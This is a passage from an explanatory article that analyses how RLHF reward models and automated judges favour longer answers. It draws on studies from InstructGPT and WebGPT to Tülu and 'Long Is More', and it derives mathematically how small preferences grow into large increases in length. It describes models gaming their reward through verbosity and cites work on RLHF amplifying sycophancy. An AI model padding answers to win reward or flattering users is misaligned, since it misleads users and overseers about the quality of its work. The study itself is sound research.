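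| Effect of the edit | People | Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

The reward models nearly matched people on edits that added text but fell 10 to 13 percentage points behind on edits that removed it. The paper's main text gives 62.6% instead of 66.0% for the larger model, which would make the shortfall slightly bigger. This is better evidence of length bias than the regression, because someone had deliberately shortened each summary to improve it. People also preferred the edited summary less often when the edit shortened it than when it lengthened it. People may share some of the bias, or it may be harder to improve a 40-token summary by cutting it.

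In another test, which came close to measuring pure verbosity, the researchers scored a post's title as if it were a summary, and then scored the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58.4% of the time. The larger model did better than the smaller one when the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. It scored the original summary higher in 74.5% of those cases, compared with only 34.3% for the smaller model. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and such posts often ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of a good summary.

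Finally, the researchers measured how often different judges preferred the longer of two summaries. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy, so a better policy that happened to write more could not explain the result. The labellers had a mild preference for length, and the larger reward model's was a little stronger. For summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the reward model 60.3%. For summaries by the feedback model, labellers did so 55.8% of the time and the reward model 59.8%.

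### Giving each summary a budget

In September 2021, another OpenAI team with many of the same members tried to deal with length before collecting labels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarise whole novels. A model first summarised passages of about 600 tokens, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had covered the book. Labellers compared summaries at each level and read only the text the model had been given, so they didn't need to read the novel.

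Wu and colleagues cited the earlier Reddit result and worried that if labellers preferred longer summaries, the models would write the longest ones the limits allowed. They therefore changed the question, asking labellers how good a summary was for its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labellers were to imagine that each writer had been given exactly that "budget" and choose the summary that used its budget better.

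The researchers report that length then had an insignificant effect on summary quality, and that they no longer needed to control for it. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how large an effect they could have missed. The lengths of the summaries are more informative. Unlike the Reddit models, these models mostly did not drift towards the top of their range. They did not often reach their limits, which were 128 tokens for the first level, 192 for the second and 384 above that. The researchers had raised the highest limit from 192 partway through the project, but typical lengths stayed much closer to 192 than to 384.

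The instruction was not the only difference that could have reduced length bias. The guidelines also told labellers to penalise trivial details as well as important omissions, which made padding a fault in itself. The people who wrote example summaries for supervised training were given suggested lengths, mostly between 100 and 200 tokens, and the KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from what it had learned from those examples. Many of the labellers had also had a lot of practice on the Reddit project. To isolate the effect of the instruction, the researchers would have needed a second group of labellers to judge the same pairs without it, and they report no such comparison.

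Still, there is reason to think the instruction helped. The persuasion experiment by Wood and colleagues suggests that readers may not notice when length influences them, which would make an instruction to ignore length hard to follow. With the budget question, labellers instead look at the length and expect more from the longer text, which a careful labeller can do.

The instruction also changes what the labels measure. Suppose the 200-token summary covers twice as much of the plot as the 100-token one, and both are equally well written. Under the budget rule, labellers should rate them about equally, although a reader who wants to know what happens in the book may find the longer one more useful. The labels then contain little information about how long a summary should be, and the researchers have to set the length themselves through limits and examples. This works for summaries, where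 someone can choose a target length in advance. It would be much harder for an assistant, because one question may need a sentence and the next a page.

### Answers without a budget

The projects that moved from summaries to open-ended answers did not adopt the budget rule. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could mark every claim for its relevance and how well the references supported it. The instructions listed the criteria for the final choice in order of priority: unsupported information, answering the core question, additional helpful information (even if it did not answer the question directly), coherence, and irrelevant information, which came last except in extreme cases.

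Contractors who followed this order would often choose the longer answer, because useful extras could help an answer and irrelevant ones would do it little harm. Singhal and colleagues later found that the longer answer won 55.7% of these comparisons. That is not enough to show that the contractors were biased, since they may have been following instructions. It does leave some doubt about the main results, which were not corrected for length: people preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

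The contractors' separate ratings of irrelevant information might have helped distinguish padding from content, but the final reward models were trained only on the overall choice. Nakano and colleagues tried training on some of the extra ratings and found no significant gain in accuracy. This was a reasonable test of whether the ratings helped predict labels, but it could not show whether they reduced a bias, because a reward model that shares the labellers' bias predicts their labels better.

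*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first large RLHF project, in which crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. They agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

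The reward models trained on these choices were correct on 86% of a separate set of test comparisons, but made three confident errors. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one looked thorough but was misleading. In the worst case, someone asked how American presidential elections work, and one response apologised for not knowing. The reward models strongly favoured the other response, which was several times longer and explained the Electoral College but got some of the numbers wrong.

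This example doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer response also contained a good deal of correct information, and some users would find it more useful than an apology. Bai and colleagues suggest a different cause, that people had written the misleading answer while the reward models had learned only from text written by models. Still, the example resembles the copying problem of 2019, because the crowdworkers could quickly see that an answer looked thorough, and the researchers did not expect them to check many facts.

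Stiennon and colleagues traced the growth in length under RLHF to labellers' preferences, and showed that the reward model favoured length slightly more than the labellers did. Nakano and colleagues' best system used no reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, so a reward model that favoured length could still have made its answers longer. According to Singhal and colleagues, researchers nonetheless largely dismissed the growth as an artefact of the training algorithm, which was an odd conclusion to draw from these early papers. If the preference for length is in the labels and the reward model, a better algorithm might only find the long answers faster.

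## What do T0 and multitask prompted training show about length?

Developers can also train a language model to follow instructions without preference labels. In multitask prompted training, they take existing datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and summarising, rewrite each example as a plain-language request, and fine-tune the model to give the dataset's answer. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used this method to build T0, an 11-billion-parameter model released in October 2021. The paper didn't evaluate the quality of T0's writing, but over the next two years other researchers had people and LLM judges compare models trained this way with other assistants, and the judges preferred the other assistants by wide margins.

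### Training without judges

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A dataset for it might store each example as two sentences and a number. One T0 template turns the sentences into the question "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and the number into "yes", "maybe" or "no". Thirty-six contributors wrote templates, and the researchers used 62 datasets covering 12 tasks for training and evaluation.

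T0 learned to imitate target answers, as a model does in SFT. The researchers cut off targets after 256 tokens, very roughly 190 words. A target such as "maybe" is far below this limit, so the cut could affect only the longest targets, such as when a prompt gave a summary and asked for the full document.

The researchers tested T0 on four tasks they had left out of its training entirely: natural language inference, completing a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3's accuracy on nine of the 11 datasets from these tasks, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. The model chose from a list of options in these tests, so its score did not depend on its ability to write sentences.

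In the T0 paper, Sanh and colleagues briefly note that they did not adjust the likelihoods of answer options for length, "for simplicity". They collected no preference labels, from people or models, and do not discuss verbosity as a confound in such labels. T0 also cannot show that the problem is older than RLHF, because Stiennon and colleagues had corrected their RLHF results for length a year earlier. The older evidence comes from essay marking and document retrieval.

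### Long and short options

The remark concerns rank classification, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question by giving each option a likelihood, and the evaluator takes the most likely option as the model's answer. The score of an option is the sum, over its tokens, of

log P(token | question and earlier tokens).

Each term is zero or negative, so, as in machine translation, extra tokens never raise the total.

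Suppose the question is why a council closed a bridge, and the options are "A flood" and "Engineers found cracks in the supports". Treat each word as one token. If the model gives each token of the short option a probability of 0.3, its score is 2 × ln 0.3, or −2.41. If it gives each token of the long option a probability of 0.6, the score is 6 × ln 0.6, or −3.06. The short option wins, even though the model gives each word of the long one twice the probability. Dividing each score by the number of tokens gives −1.20 and −0.51, so the long option wins.

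The research group EleutherAI maintains an evaluation harness, a program for running language models through standard tests. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains the harness's scoring rules. The harness reports accuracy under the plain total as "acc", and accuracy under the total divided by the number of bytes in the option as "acc_norm". In the example, the options have 7 and 38 characters, at one byte each, so their scores are −0.34 and −0.08, and the long option wins again. EleutherAI prefers bytes to tokens because models split text into tokens differently, so two models could give every option the same total likelihood and still get different averages per token.

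GPT-3's developers scored the options in most tasks by their average log-likelihood per token. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, they instead took each option's log-likelihood given the question and subtracted its log-likelihood without the question. This measures how much the question raises the option's likelihood. It also removes much of the penalty on length, because having many tokens lowers both likelihoods. EleutherAI points out that GPT-3's developers gave no reason for treating these three differently, except that it improved performance.

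Dividing an option's total log probability by its length can easily overcorrect. The first word of an option is often hard to predict, while later words are easier because they follow from it. Suppose the first token of any option has a log probability of −2 and each later token has −0.5. An option with n tokens has a total of −1.5 − 0.5n, which falls as n grows, and an average of −0.5 − 1.5/n, which rises. A two-token option scores higher than a six-token one on the total (−2.5 against −4.5) but lower on the average (−1.25 against −0.75), though they differ only in length. In this example, adding 0.5 to the total for each token would remove the effect of length.

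Nearly five years after T0, Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found the same pattern in real benchmarks. Plain totals tend to penalise longer options, and normalising by length often over-corrects and favours them. Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes each option's probability using an explicit assumption about how long answers are likely to be, which removes linear effects of length. It needs no extra runs of the model, and it had less length bias than either of the usual rules across the benchmarks tested.

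The choice of scoring rule may have affected the comparison between T0 and GPT-3. The rule matters little when the options are "yes" and "no", but on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, the options are whole clauses. T0 did worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with a median accuracy across prompts of only 33.65%. When the researchers removed the instructions from the prompts, the median rose to 57.93%, so the instructions account for much of the low score. Sanh and colleagues don't report a length-normalised score, so it is hard to say how much the scoring rule lowered T0's accuracy.

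Plain likelihood scoring in T0 favours short options, which is the opposite of the bias in preference labels, so T0 is not an early case of evaluators rewarding verbosity. The bias comes entirely from adding up token log-probabilities, which are negative, and not from a judge preferring the shorter option.

### InstructGPT against T0 and FLAN

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) compared multitask prompted training with RLHF. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that they trained first on demonstrations written by hired labellers and then with RLHF. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from T0's training data. They did the same with FLAN, a similar collection from another team.

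The models then answered requests like those customers were sending to OpenAI. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the T0-trained model 79% of the time and to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points.

Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, public datasets mostly contain tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets may lack the variety of requests that real users make.

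Both explanations are plausible, but neither mentions length, and the appendices contain no control for it. They give the lengths of the prompts and of the labellers' demonstrations, but not of the answers that labellers compared. Labellers rated each answer's overall quality and checked it for 11 properties, such as invented facts and violent content, but padding was not one of them.

The labelling instructions for InstructGPT listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as one sign of a helpful answer, and said that a good answer does not repeat information from the question. InstructGPT did not always meet this standard. One published prompt defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. A labeller's demonstration has 14 words, while InstructGPT's answer has 55 and begins by defining "serendipity" again. The researchers hand-picked the prompt from a small batch,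 so it doesn't show how common such answers were.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model wrote that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors it would depend on. They suspect that this came partly from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about knowledge. If so, a preference for hedging made answers longer, even if labellers didn't care about length itself.

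The researchers also helped the T0- and FLAN-trained models by saving several versions of each during fine-tuning and using the one that scored highest on InstructGPT's own reward model. If that reward model favoured longer answers, this would have selected versions that wrote more.

InstructGPT's lead over the T0-trained model seems to have come about equally from the labellers' demonstrations and from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared each model with a 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which had learned from the demonstrations without any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0-trained model won 26.8%. In log-odds, the T0-trained model trailed the SFT model by about as much as the SFT model trailed InstructGPT. The equal split is only approximate, since the two gaps together imply that InstructGPT should beat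 the T0-trained model 88% of the time, but it won 79%.

Those demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that contractors wrote and 88 tokens for customers' prompts. So a model doesn't need to learn from very long answers to beat one trained on T0 data, though the SFT model may still have written longer answers than the T0-trained one.

### Same model, different training answers

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 12 different datasets. These included Flan V2, a later collection in the style of T0 and FLAN, and ShareGPT, a set of conversations that chatbot users had shared online. The researchers tested each copy on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. They also used AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared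 each copy's answers with those of Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. The table shows six of the datasets, with the average length of their training answers in tokens.

| Training data | Average answer length | MMLU (%) | GSM (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 53.2 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
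| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 212.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

The Flan V2 and ShareGPT models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but on AlpacaEval GPT-4 preferred the Flan V2 model to Davinci-003 in 3.2% of comparisons and the ShareGPT model in 70.5%. The ShareGPT model scored twice as high on programming (34.1% against 16.8%) and much lower on questions in several languages (30.5 against 47.2). MMLU may also overstate the Flan V2 model's knowledge, because Flan V2 contains many exercises in a similar format. Even so, no other benchmark separated the two models nearly as widely as AlpacaEval did.

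The two Alpaca datasets make a cleaner comparison because they contain the same 52,002 instructions. Davinci-003 wrote the answers in the original, and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca, which are two and a half times as long. The win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%, while MMLU rose by less than two points. One of Ouyang and colleagues' explanations, a lack of variety in the requests, cannot account for this gap. But GPT-4's answers were probably better as well as longer, and since GPT-4 was also the judge, it may have rated answers higher for being in its own style.

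Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. Repetition adds length but no unique tokens, so this count is closer to a measure of varied length than of length alone. Wang and colleagues also built a dummy judge that always picks the response with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's but explained 91% of the variation in them. They concluded that the number of unique tokens considerably affected GPT-4's judgments, but was not the only factor.

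These figures may exaggerate the effect of length on the judge. Each data point is a whole model, and the models that wrote more may also have answered better, since a dataset with long, varied answers probably teaches other useful things. Determining whether GPT-4 responded to length or quality would require examining its individual verdicts between answers of similar quality.

Comparisons across model sizes are harder to explain by quality. Wang and colleagues trained the Tülu models on a mixture of human-written data and answers from OpenAI's models. The 65-billion-parameter Tülu scored 59.2% on MMLU and 59.0% on GSM, far above the 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model's 49.3% and 27.0%. But on AlpacaEval the ShareGPT model won 70.5% of its comparisons, while the larger Tülu won 61.8%. AlpacaEval's requests are more open-ended than these benchmarks, so the ShareGPT model may have been better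 at them, but Tülu's stronger knowledge and reasoning seem likely to have helped it at least somewhat.

### Acceptable or preferred

Wang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation in which 18 researchers and students judged answers to 332 instructions. The annotators first decided whether each answer was acceptable on its own, then compared answers in pairs. An acceptable answer had to do what the user asked, contain no significant errors and not repeat itself.

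On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu had a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-written data (43.4%), in which most answers are short. But the human annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Wang and colleagues take this reversal as further evidence that pairwise comparison can hide a model's deficiencies.

The reversal fits the idea that GPT-4 rewarded length, but people had replaced GPT-4 as the judge, and they were asked whether each answer was acceptable rather than which was better. The annotators never compared these two models directly, and they might have agreed with GPT-4 if they had. A brief, correct answer can be acceptable and still lose to a fuller one, which a user might reasonably prefer. When the annotators did compare answers, they preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to the model of the same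 size trained only on human-written data, so they, like GPT-4, liked what the longer training answers taught.

### How much could length explain?

Length could explain some of these gaps, but probably not all of them. We can estimate how biased GPT-4 would have to be to produce the gap between Flan V2 and ShareGPT from length alone. In log-odds, win rates of 3.2% and 70.5% are 4.28 apart. Nothing in the published figures gives the length of the Flan V2 model's answers on AlpacaEval, so assume that the two models' answers differed as much as their training answers, by a factor of 11.5. In the regression that Stiennon and colleagues used, length adds β × log(L_A / L_B) to the log-odds. Length alone would then require

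β = 4.28 / ln 11.5 ≈ 1.75.

With this β, a judge would choose the longer of two equally good answers 77% of the time if it were twice as long, and 86% of the time if it were 2.8 times as long, as in Soumik's tests with padded copies. The most biased judge in those tests scored +0.44, which corresponds to choosing the padded copy about 72% of the time with ties split evenly. The GPT-4 of 2023 could have been more biased than that, and the effect of length may not keep growing with the logarithm of the ratio. Still, the calculation suggests that the ShareGPT model won partly because of its content.

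The calculation can't be done for InstructGPT because the answer lengths are missing. If its answers averaged three times the length of the T0-trained model's, length alone would explain its 79% win rate only if labellers chose the longer of two equally good answers 79% of the time at that ratio. Labellers in the Reddit experiment chose the longer summary about 56% of the time, but those summaries differed much less in length.

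It is also odd to assume that the answers to most of these requests are "equally good". If a customer asks for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, and a model trained mostly on brief answers writes one sentence, it has not written a story. A labeller who prefers the other model's answer is not showing length bias, because that answer has more of what Robertson and Walker call scope.

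A matched-length test would separate these possibilities better, but it is hard to design. The simplest approach is to keep only pairs of answers that are about equally long. This would mostly select questions such as "What is the capital of California?", which any model answers in a line and on which the models differ least, and it would remove almost all requests for stories.

The researchers therefore have to change the lengths themselves, and each way of doing so can harm the answers. A long answer cut off in the middle is worse than one written to be short. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished produces rambling. A fair test would ask each model for answers of a given length, check that the answers are that length, and repeat this at other lengths so that neither model always works outside its usual range.

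### Training on the longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning it on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared it with models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest (AlpaGasus), and on LIMA, 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected and written by hand.

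GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers over all three comparison models. Against LIMA, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, with the rest tied. This is surprising because GPT-3.5 had rated most of the long examples only 3.5 out of 5, well below the AlpaGasus examples. The model may have learned to write long answers, and GPT-4 may have favoured them for their length.

The comparison with LIMA is some evidence against this. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the longest from Alpaca, but the two models wrote answers of similar length. For the other two rivals, Zhao and colleagues had to match the lengths. In one test they stopped the rivals from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on long examples. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, acting as judges, still clearly preferred that model's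 answers. But the test put the rivals at a disadvantage by making them continue past the point where they would have stopped, so it shows only that forced length doesn't help.

Their other test was fairer. Using a different starting model, Mistral-7B, they asked the Alpaca-trained model to write a certain number of paragraphs, which brought its average to 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on long examples. For the comparison with AlpaGasus, they also asked the model trained on long examples to use as few words as possible, and it averaged 158 tokens to AlpaGasus's 143. Both judges preferred the model trained on long examples each time, even when its answers were slightly shorter on average. This is the best evidence in the paper that long training answers teach something besides length. However, matching average lengths does not match the lengths within each pair of answers, and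 following an instruction about length may have made some answers worse.

The remaining checks are less convincing. Human raters preferred the model trained on long examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had told them to ignore length, but they may not have been able to, since the preferred model's answers were about three times as long as the other's on AlpacaEval. The researchers also raised the limit on answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer of their best Llama-2-7B model grew by 38%, and its win rate barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%. But only answers that had reached the old limit could grow, so this shows the effect of making very long answers even longer.

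The AlpacaEval results provide a better argument. By then the benchmark used a stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates were much lower, and its developers had not yet added their correction for length. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 review and rewrite the 1,000 long training answers. The model trained on the rewritten answers had a win rate of 6.00%, compared with 3.16% for the model trained on the originals, although its answers were about 4% shorter. The models trained on LIMA and the full Alpaca dataset had the same win rate (2.74%), although the LIMA model's answers were more than twice as long. So length did not determine the win rate, at least among these weak models, where a few wins in 805 comparisons can change the ranking.

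Zhao and colleagues overstate their case when they call their analyses "conclusive evidence" that length bias does not explain their results. Their claim that their models beat the rivals across all tasks and methods is true mainly of the models trained on rewritten answers. The model trained on the original long answers did worse than LIMA on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, the two were almost equal (3.96 and 3.95). With Mistral as the starting model, LIMA did better on MT-Bench, by 6.18 to 5.80.

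None of these tests included a model trained on T0 or Flan data. Such a model might be difficult to prompt for longer answers, since its training data contains few of them. Zhao and colleagues could not find a prompt that reliably changed the length of Llama-2-7B's answers, even after the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca. Prompting the competing model for shorter answers would be easier, and would at least show how much of its lead remains on questions that can be answered in one sentence.

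## How does RLHF turn a small preference for length into a large one?

Preference labels usually favour the longer response only mildly, but a model trained on them can write answers twice as long as before. When Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on the WebGPT labels, in which the longer answer was preferred only 55.7% of the time, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The mathematics of RLHF predicts this growth even if every step works as designed. Reward models also seem to learn length more easily than subtler signs of quality, which increases the growth further.

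### From odds to probabilities

The reward model comes first. For each labelled pair, training tries to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Suppose that two responses differ only in length, and that labellers choose the one with 40 more tokens 60% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which is 0.01 per token. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly therefore records the preference at its true size.

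The next step trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over the policy's own responses, π_ref is the model that training started from, and KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. The constant β sets the weight of the KL penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the earlier regressions on length. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

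π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting distribution with each response reweighted by its reward.

Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B cancels Z(x) and gives the ratio of their probabilities. Training multiplies this ratio by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which is the labellers' odds of preferring A raised to the power 1/β. If labellers prefer A by 60 to 40, their odds are 1.5. Training then multiplies the ratio by about 7.6 if β is 0.2 (1.5⁵) and by about 58 if β is 0.1 (1.5¹⁰). It would multiply the ratio by 1.5, matching the labellers' odds, only if β were 1.

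The size of the rewards matters as well as their order because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can agree on the better response in every pair and still produce policies whose responses differ greatly in length, so a developer can't use a reward model's accuracy on labels to predict how much longer responses will get.

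### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the lengths of a model's responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. Reward rises by 0.01 per token, independently of everything else that affects it. The best policy then gives a length L a weight proportional to

exp(−(L − 100)² / (2 × 1600)) × exp(0.01 × L / β).

Completing the square turns this into another normal curve, with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by 0.01 × 1600 / β. The last column of the table shows how often the same labellers would prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's if the responses differed only in length.

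| β | Rise in mean length (tokens) | New mean length (tokens) | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 116 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 180 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 160 | 260 | 82% |

The labellers are no more biased in the last row than in the first. In the original labels, the preferred response would be only about 15 tokens longer than the rejected one on average, a difference that someone looking at the dataset might reasonably consider harmless.

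Only about 2% of the starting model's responses reach 180 tokens, and about 3 in 100,000 reach 260. Labellers would have compared very few responses that long, so there is little evidence that reward should keep rising at those lengths. People presumably get tired of long answers at some point, but a reward model may have been trained on too few of them to learn where that point is.

In real training, developers also usually stop before the policy reaches the optimum, and they cap the length of responses. The example is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change and its dependence on β than to the number of tokens.

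The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning when a system keeps the best of 64 answers, as WebGPT did. If the reward depended only on length and rose by even a tiny amount per token, this procedure would choose the longest of the 64, which would average about 194 tokens in this example. The size of the increase wouldn't matter, because choosing the best answer uses only the order of the rewards.

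### Features that merely accompany reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any measurable feature of a response. When optimization is weak, training changes the average of a feature by approximately

Cov(feature, reward) / β,

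where Cov is the covariance between the feature and the reward among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. If the feature is length, the covariance in the worked example is 0.01 × 1600, or 16, and dividing by β gives the rise in the table. The approximation happens to be exact there because the lengths are normal.

Length can grow during RLHF even if the reward model doesn't reward length itself. If the starting model's more accurate responses also tend to be longer, a reward for accuracy alone covaries positively with length. So growth in length after RLHF doesn't prove that the reward model is biased toward longer responses.

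The formula also suggests that length will grow more on prompts whose answers vary widely in length, such as requests for advice, than on questions with one-line answers. Halving the standard deviation in the example to 20 tokens would cut the rise at β = 0.2 from 80 tokens to 20.

Strong optimization is less predictable. The exact version of the theorem replaces the reward r with exp(r/β), which gives enormous weight to a few responses with very high rewards. If a reward model scored longer responses slightly lower on average but gave its highest scores to a handful of long ones, the policy would become wordier once β was small enough. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses like this. In their experiments, which measured agreement with users rather than length, sycophantic responses often had higher rewards, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration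 they considered.

Combining the theorem with the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough rule. If preferences are mild and the pairs come from the starting model, the average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses is about equal to the covariance between length and reward, so the expected growth in length is about that difference divided by β. With β at 0.1, a dataset whose preferred responses average 5 tokens longer than the rejected ones would add about 50 tokens to the average response.

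More labels would make the estimate of this difference more precise, but would not shrink the difference itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises related work on machine learning in general, in which researchers found that bias amplification depends on the model's capacity, the length of training and the size of the training set. They also found that amplification does not steadily rise or fall as the training set grows.

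### Easy examples

In practice, the reward model may give length more weight than the labels do, although the discussion so far has assumed that it matches them. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model for Reddit summaries chose the longer summary slightly more often than people did.

To look for the cause, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for five passes over the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded its margin on every pair, which is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The sign of the margin shows whether the model ranked the pair correctly, and its size shows how confidently. They then averaged each pair's margins across the passes and grouped the pairs by that average.

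Most pairs had an average margin close to zero, so the model learned little about them. The longer response had usually won in the groups with large positive margins and lost in those with large negative margins, where the model had wrongly scored the longer response much higher. Between these extremes, the share of pairs in which the longer response won rose steadily with the margin. The pattern was strongest for WebGPT.

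Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of "easy" examples, in which length predicts the label, may dominate what the reward model learns. Differences in quality are a poor explanation for the model's confident mistakes, since people had preferred the shorter answer in those pairs. Some labels are surely wrong, but it would be strange for the labellers' errors to line up with length so neatly. Quality could still explain the model's confident successes, if the longer answers were so much fuller that any competent judge would pick them.

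The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a reward model has to compress everything people care about into one number, and that length survives this compression because it is easier to represent than conciseness. This seems plausible, because a reader can judge length without understanding the text, whereas conciseness depends on what the question required. But the argument also implies that every reward model should favour long answers, and some newer ones favour short ones.

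### How much of the improvement is length?

Singhal and colleagues then asked how much of RLHF's improvement length explains. They used the three datasets described earlier: about 19,600 human comparisons from WebGPT, 100,000 pairs from Stack Exchange and 40,000 from RLCD. They started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They estimated win rates with 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, that compared answers to 500 prompts per dataset.

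| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length heuristic accuracy of the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
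| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT also had the greatest growth in length, despite its mildly skewed labels. A high correlation between reward and length may mean that the reward model has learned little else, rather than that it gives length a large weight. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of the labels correctly, against 70% for Stack Exchange and 80% for RLCD.

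The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after RLHF inside each band, to measure how much of the reward gain remained among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a version with a KL penalty three times as heavy, whose answers averaged 120 tokens. The gain in that run was much smaller, and 15% of it remained within the bands, which is still a low share. The Stack Exchange result probably differs because those answers were already close to the 256-token limit before RLHF, so the policy couldn't raise its reward much by writing more.

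The band comparison measures the reward model's scores, and a longer answer may deserve its higher score. The published samples include some longer answers that do and some that don't. Someone asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The SFT model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups, while the RLHF model correctly picked iron and aluminium nails and explained at length why the other mixtures wouldn't separate. Someone else asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. The RLHF model's answer began with much the same point, went on to discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

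The last row of the table comes from a more striking experiment. Singhal and colleagues threw away the learned reward model and rewarded only length, with

1 − |length / target − 1|.

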